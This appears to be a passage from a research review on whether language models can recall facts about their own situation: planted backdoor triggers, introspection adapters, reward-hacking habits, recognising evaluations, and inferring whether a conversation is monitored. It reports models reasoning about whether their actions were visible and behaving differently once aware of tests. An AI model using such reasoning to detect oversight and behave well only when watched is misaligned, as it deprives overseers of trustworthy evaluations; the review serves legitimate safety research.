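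Before asking, they added an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the frozen model. To build it, they recorded the network's internal activity h just before it responded to prompts P from its own fine-tuning data, and just before it responded to neutral prompts N. The average difference,

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)],

approximates the state in which the model is about to show the hidden behaviour. They then trained the adapter to move the network's activity towards v while the model answered questions about itself. Another part of the training kept it describing the behaviour in plain English, since it might otherwise start answering in French.

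The fine-tuning prompts produce this state, partly because many of them contain the trigger, but an ordinary question about the model's behaviour does not. The adapter supplies, inside the network, part of the cue that the question lacks. Someone with access to the model's weights and training data has to build the adapter, so a model that describes its behaviour with one has not recalled the fact unaided.

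The models succeeded on 66 per cent of questions on average with the adapter. Without it, three of the models gave no correct description in 500 answers each.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether the adapter was only repeating the content of the training data. They built an adapter for each of five versions of the French-speaking model, taken from different points in its training. They scored how well each version had learned the behaviour, from 0 to 1, by how much more French it wrote with the marker than without it. Versions that scored 0.26 or lower described their behaviour on at most 8 per cent of questions, while those that scored 0.70 or higher did so on more than 50 per cent. The training data were the same throughout, so the change probably reflects what the model had learned, though the evidence comes from a single behaviour.

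The same kind of French-speaking model also succeeded on 27 per cent of questions without an adapter, so it already had some ability to report the behaviour. The adapter strengthened that ability.

### Behaviours without their conditions

Even with the adapter, the models did not reliably report when the behaviour occurs. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the description of the behaviour, and they note that correct descriptions often came with an invented condition. For example, a model might correctly report that it switches to French but wrongly add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish.

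Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found a similar gap with an adapter trained on many models whose hidden behaviours were known. They applied it to nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter produced at least one correct report that the model would comply with harmful requests, but no report mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages and no model had learned to produce them. This is the prediction-target condition applied to a fact about the model's own behaviour.

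They also tested a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and had picked up dozens of habits that the system scored highly. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but its answers never mentioned their shared aim of raising its score.

Without the adapter, larger models were no better at reporting their behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and all gave correct reports less than 10 per cent of the time. With the adapter, accuracy rose from 37.7 per cent in the smallest model to 77.3 per cent in the largest.

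### Self-descriptions without added weights

Models do better unaided when their behaviour has no narrow trigger. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, without examples of their behaviour in the prompt. Their self-descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer. However, a question about harmfulness already mentions the trait, so it is easier to answer than a request to name an unknown trigger. A model trained to write harmful text might also call itself harmful only because it now writes that way about everything.

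An accurate self-description may also reflect general knowledge about AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour just as well as answers about the model itself. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Many tests of self-knowledge lack this kind of control. The control matters less when the planted behaviour is one that nobody would expect of a typical chatbot.

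The wording of a question can also affect whether a model reports a rule it follows. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to avoid five common ingredients when it wrote recipes. It avoided all five in about 90 per cent of dishes. When asked what a chef would use that it would avoid, it named 0.16 of the five on average, fewer than the untrained model's 0.48. When it was asked what it would use itself, 87.8 per cent of its answers correctly predicted whether an ingredient would appear in its recipes, compared with 77.4 per cent for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

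This looks like a cue failure, but the training may simply have made the model less likely to write those ingredients' names. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model named at least one of the five for 93 per cent of dishes, and the trained model did so for only 36 per cent. A model that avoids a word everywhere cannot easily list it as something it avoids. Adding 20 examples of the correct list to the training data did not help.

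### Hints in the question

In most of these tests, researchers told the model that there might be something to find. In the trigger experiment, the instructions explained what a backdoor was, asked the model to look for one in itself, and said that the trigger worked on any request and was absent from the one shown. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained their adapter on answers that began by agreeing that the model had an unusual habit. Such prompts can also produce false reports. Across Kutsyk and Zieliński's eight models, 29 per cent of answers with their adapter described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 59 per cent with the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues.

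The planted facts also differ from much of what a deployed model could learn about itself. No document described the backdoored models' triggers, whereas a deployed model may have been trained on its developer's published account of how it was tested, and might recall that account without inferring anything from its own behaviour. But an account of a safety test might appear only once in the training data, without the 300 paraphrases that helped the models in *Taken out of context*.

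None of these experiments tested whether a model would bring up a fact about itself without being asked, during an unrelated task. The chatbot experiment came closest because its prompts never mentioned the descriptions the model had to use, but most of the prompts included the chatbot's name.

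## Which situational facts a model could not write down

Researchers have tested models directly on only a few situational facts, such as planted triggers and the habits of invented chatbots. For most others, an assessor has to predict from the general evidence on recall whether a model could write the fact in a reasoning trace. The prediction depends on four questions:

1. Has the model encoded the fact?
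2. Does the situation supply a cue from which the learned link runs?
3. If not, can the model list the candidates?
4. Can it check each candidate in the forward direction?

Suppose the paper on a safety test called Harbour begins, "Harbour tests whether a model will falsify shipping records." A model trained before the paper came out has not learned the name. A model that has learned the sentence can recall what Harbour involves if the prompt names it. During the test, however, the model would see only some shipping records, and learning the sentence does not create a link from those records to the name. The model could still list the safety tests it knows and recall what each involves, which would let it identify Harbour if the test is on the list and the model remembers its description correctly.

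A model that has not encoded a fact may still infer it. Chaudhry and colleagues invented hierarchies of categories, and the training documents stated only one fact about some of these categories, such as the larger category each belonged to. Reasoning considerably improved the model's ability to infer other facts about them. Similarly, a model that has encoded only which company built it can infer more about itself from what it has learned about that company's models.

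### Three senses of "could not"

An assessor who reports that a model could not write down a fact may mean any of three things:

- **Never.** Neither the weights nor the context contain the fact, and the model cannot infer it from what they do contain. Longer reasoning does not help, and neither does training the model to reason better.
- **Not within this length of reasoning.** The model could find the fact by listing and checking candidates, but the trace ends first.
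- **Not without further training.** The weights hold the fact, but the model does not reach it from the cues it has. Further training could change this without stating the answer, as the bridge sentences of Ma and colleagues did for about half of their reverse questions.

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, shows when "never" applies. Let X be the fact, W the weights, C the text the model starts with and R the reasoning trace. If the model has no tools, R depends only on W, C and the random numbers used in sampling, so

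I(X; R) ≤ I(X; W, C).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the weights and the starting text carry no information about X, the right-hand side is zero, so a trace of any length carries none either. The model might still write the truth by luck, but nothing in the trace would distinguish the true statement from the false ones.

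If the model has encoded the fact or can infer it, the right-hand side of the inequality is above zero, so the inequality does not rule out success. "Never" is therefore strictly true only for facts that the model has not encoded and cannot infer.

A strict reversal with too many candidates to list comes very close to being a fact the model could not write down. Suppose each independent guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right name. The model would need about 693,000 guesses, or about 21 million tokens at 30 tokens per guess, for an even chance of writing the name at least once. If the model's check wrongly accepted one name in 10,000, it would also accept about 69 wrong names among those guesses.

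In practice such a model will not find the name, however long it reasons. But the fact is still in its weights, and a small change in the prompt could bring it out. Given the first name, the model might supply the surname and then confirm the rest. If the fact is not in the weights, a hint helps only by supplying the missing information.

### The four questions applied

The table applies the questions to six situational facts. It lists a test's purpose and name separately because the evidence on each is different.

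| Situational fact | Encoded? | Cue in the situation? | Can the model list and check candidates? | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's published policy | Probably, if public before the training data ended | Yes, once the developer or the subject comes up | Rarely necessary | It can write the policy down, except for later changes | Inference from forward recall of other facts |
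| The purpose of a test, given only what the test looks like | Yes, in general terms | Often | Yes, since there are few broad purposes | It can often identify the broad purpose, but not if the test closely resembles real use | Experiments |
| The name of a test, given only what the test looks like | Only if published before the training data ended | A weak one, if documents give the name first | Yes for well-known tests, doubtful for obscure ones | Sometimes it can; otherwise not within this length, or never if the test is unpublished | Inference, with support from an experiment on naming economics papers |
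| A rare input that changes its behaviour | Only as a link from the input to the behaviour | No, unless the input is present | No, since almost any phrase could be the input | Not without further training | Experiments on small models with planted triggers |
| Events after its training data ends | No | No | It can list possible outcomes but has no stored fact to check them against | Never, unless it can infer the event | Inference |
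| Whether this particular conversation is monitored | No, though it may know the general policy | Only if the text contains a sign of monitoring | It can list both answers but cannot check them from memory | Never more than an estimate, unless there is such a sign | Inference |

The developer's policy is the easiest case. Text about a company's policy usually names the company before it describes the rules, so a model that can name its developer has a cue that matches that order. But the policy it recalls may be out of date. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles risks from its models, took effect on 2 April 2026. A model whose training data ended before the company announced that version can recall only an earlier one, and may have nothing to indicate that the rules have changed.

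Recalling a policy from one of its effects is harder. If a security rule blocks a model's request for a file, the model sees an error message and has to recall the rule. This is a reverse question if documents name the rule before its effects. But a company has a limited number of such rules, so the model should often be able to find the right one by listing them and checking each.

Listing candidates gives a model no realistic chance of finding a rare input that changes its behaviour. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and the model has no stored descriptions of them to compare, so it would have to predict its response to each one. Writing the right phrase in the trace might trigger the behaviour and so reveal it, but a model that learned to react to a phrase in users' messages may not react to it in its own text. Models in the trigger-naming experiments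 almost never named their triggers without special training, which fits this account. If the developer had published the trigger, naming it would be an ordinary recall problem for a model trained on the published document.

A model can infer some events that happened after its training data ends. It can reasonably assume that a scheduled election took place and that its developer has released newer models, but it can't infer who won the election any better than a forecaster with the same data could.

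### Whether anyone is monitoring this conversation

A model has no stored fact about whether the current conversation is being monitored, because the conversation did not exist during training. It can easily list the two possible answers, yes and no, but it can only estimate how likely each is. Suppose a developer reviews one conversation in 100 and the model has learned this. If the text has a feature that is twice as common in reviewed conversations as in others, the odds of review rise from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2 per cent. Without such a feature, the estimate should stay at 1 per cent however long the model reasons.

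Published traces show models guessing in this way. In March 2026, OpenAI published several from an unreleased version of its reasoning model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In one, the model considers whether anyone could know that it had used code and concludes that its calls would be visible. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether anyone was looking at the calls.

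OpenAI also examined conversations from ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with its coding assistant Codex, and in 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model was aware of the setting it was actually running in.

### Recognising a test and naming it

Models are fairly good at telling that a conversation is a test and what kind of test it is. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) reports an analysis by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. When Apollo Research showed a Claude model from Anthropic the transcript of a real test and asked for its purpose, the model almost always said it tested alignment, that is, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Apollo Research describes this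 analysis as less rigorous than a published paper.

A larger measurement followed in September 2026. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. The share of answers that indicated a test gave each transcript a score S, and the researchers measured how well the scores separated the two groups:

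AUROC = P(S_test > S_real) + ½ P(S_test = S_real).

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

A model can give such scores without recalling anything about a particular test. When Li and colleagues had six models judge each other's transcripts of real use, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. The judges were apparently responding in part to writing style.

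Models are much worse at recognising a test when it looks like ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had a model act as a research assistant at an AI company. The institute took tasks from its staff's use of Anthropic's coding assistant and reran them in a simulation. When asked which of two transcripts came from the simulation, most of the Claude models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models could still tell real use from scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues note that a model could reasonably suspect a test from such a task alone, because companies probably do not yet use models for work with such high stakes. The model would be inferring this from the task, so it would not need to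 recall a document about the test.

Naming the specific test is harder. OpenAI found that the unreleased version of o3 used the word "Redwood", from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. It used the word even more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests examined. METR, an independent evaluator quoted by OpenAI, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation. These models identified the category and then supplied a name associated with it. This looks more like direct association than a search through candidates, which would have required recalling what each organisation's tests involve.

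The same difference between category and name appears in press coverage of a later model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's system card, a developer's report on a new model. According to the card, Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the company's alignment tests as "tests of some kind".

Economics provides a closer comparison for naming a source from its content. In *EconCausal* (2025), 19 models without search tools were given a study's setting, the cause it examined and the outcome it measured, and had to name the paper. Over 68 papers, closed models gave a correct title, at least one correct author and the correct journal 22.7 per cent of the time on average, and open models did so 0.6 per cent of the time. Only the final answers were scored, so the results don't show whether a model recalled a title at once or went through several.

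Naming a paper from its content is roughly a reverse question, because a paper usually gives its title and authors first, but a model can also fail because it never encoded the paper. The main task in *EconCausal* is to predict the direction of an effect, and a model's success at naming papers was not consistently related to its success at this task. *EconCausal* notes that a model that fails to identify a study may still recall its findings. Likewise, a model that cannot name a safety test could still have learned what the test's designers count as a good answer.

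### Nothing to start the search

In most recall experiments, the researchers ask a question, and the question starts the search. During an ordinary task nobody asks the model who is testing it or what its developer's policy is. Even if it could recall the fact when asked, it may have nothing in front of it that starts the search. The chance that the fact appears in a trace is

P(fact appears) = P(search starts) × P(search succeeds, given that it starts).

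A direct question sets the first factor close to 1, but without one the first factor may be small even when the second is large.

Across all the scenarios in the UK tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. Although Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly.

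Reasoning made mentions more common in both models, as would be expected if a longer trace gives the model more chances to start the search. OpenAI's results suggest that the model also needs a reason to raise the subject. One of its tests told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on. This increase did not occur with an otherwise similar prompt that said scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

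A model may also distinguish tests from real use internally without writing anything about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether their wording suggested a real user or an evaluation. On other prompts, the probe distinguished honesty-test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 of the honesty-test questions three times each, at least 93.9 per cent of every model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test.

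The two results are less directly connected than they appear. Real messages differ from test questions in subject, style and length, and the probe's score for a question hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The network may have been representing only the type of text, not whether it was being evaluated.

Heidari and colleagues then pushed the internal activity of four models towards the evaluation side while the models wrote. Three of them mentioned tests more, with largest increases ranging from 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth gave irregular results and often wrote nothing. This suggests that a change inside the network can make a model mention tests when the prompt does not. But the researchers applied the push only to test questions, so it might also have made the models mention tests during real conversations.

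### Many orders, web searches and further training

One objection to these verdicts is that documents state facts in many orders, so strict reversals may be rare. This is a good objection for well-known tests. For example, a research paper may report that a model solved grade-school mathematics problems and then name the benchmark, GSM8K, in brackets. Training on that sentence teaches a model to predict the name after a description of the test. A popular benchmark appears in many such sentences, so the model can learn to recall its name from its content. A test described in only one technical report may never appear in such a sentence, and the same is true of most details of how a particular company monitors its models.

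Tools weaken the verdicts more. A search engine can find a page from any distinctive words on it, in any order, so a model with web access does not have to recall an association in reverse. It can search for a description of a task involving falsified shipping records, find the paper on Harbour and read the name. In the inequality above, the search results add new information to the context. A fact with the verdict "never" can then become easy, as happens with news published after the training data ended.

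A search engine can find only what someone has published. A model could discover an unpublished trigger by experimenting on a copy of itself, or learn about monitoring from a log file, but only if it had access to the copy or the file. The model also has to start the search, and it may not do so if nothing in the task raises the subject.

The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning improves recall, so today's failures may disappear, and the evidence partly supports this. During o3's capabilities-focused training, the share of samples in which the model remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, because in at least one of the tests, reasoning about grading and oversight became much more common while the traces stayed about the same length.

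These figures count remarks, so they may reflect a stronger tendency to raise the subject rather than better recall. Either way, an assessor may find that a fact that rarely appeared in one version's traces appears often in the next. Training on tasks can also teach a model about its situation. A model that earns rewards only when its code passes hidden checks may learn to expect them without ever reading about them. This objection therefore succeeds against any verdict of "not without further training", but such training does not help a model work out whether a reviewer is reading the current conversation.

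### What an assessor can conclude

A model's failure to mention a fact does not show that it lacks the fact. If an assessor reads 100 independent traces and none mentions the fact, the true rate of mention could still be about 3 per cent, since at that rate all 100 traces would omit it about one time in 20. This result would be consistent with a model that can always recall the fact but tries to in only 3 per cent of tasks.

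In the 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declines to report full results for three families of test scenarios about extreme behaviour such as blackmail. Haiku 4.5 had often remarked in all three that it was being tested. Because the scenarios within each family were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model recognised them even when it did not say so.

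A fall in such remarks is just as hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about grading or oversight appeared in 54.9 per cent of samples late in o3's capabilities training but in 2.7 per cent from the released model. Misbehaviour also fell sharply. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing that reasoning down.

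When a model is asked directly, it doesn't have to start the search itself, but its answer still depends on which question is asked. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks, one on programming and one on professional work. It chose "evaluation" at most 5 per cent of the time when asked about the motivation behind the transcripts, but more than 89 per cent of the time when asked about their origin. The questions differ somewhat in meaning, since a benchmark can contain a practical task. Even so, an assessor who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model did not recognise the benchmarks.

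No wording worked best for every model. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model. That is more than half the difference between the best and worst of the 12. They treat the result of direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unasked. This is reasonable if the questions are good and the model answers honestly, but they could not test its honesty.

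A model that fails to recall a fact from one cue may recall it from another, so an assessor should vary the cues before relying on the failure. For a fact in a published document, the most informative check is the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues, in which the model continues the document. If the model passes, it may still answer questions about the fact that it previously failed, once a task supplies words similar to the document's. If it fails, the fact is more likely to be absent from the model.

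An assessor can also overestimate how well a model recognizes tests. A model that calls everything a test will be right about every test, so its answers on tests mean little unless they are compared with its answers in real use. In the UK institute's study, models labelled their own simulated runs of ordinary tasks as tests about as often as they labelled real conversations as tests.
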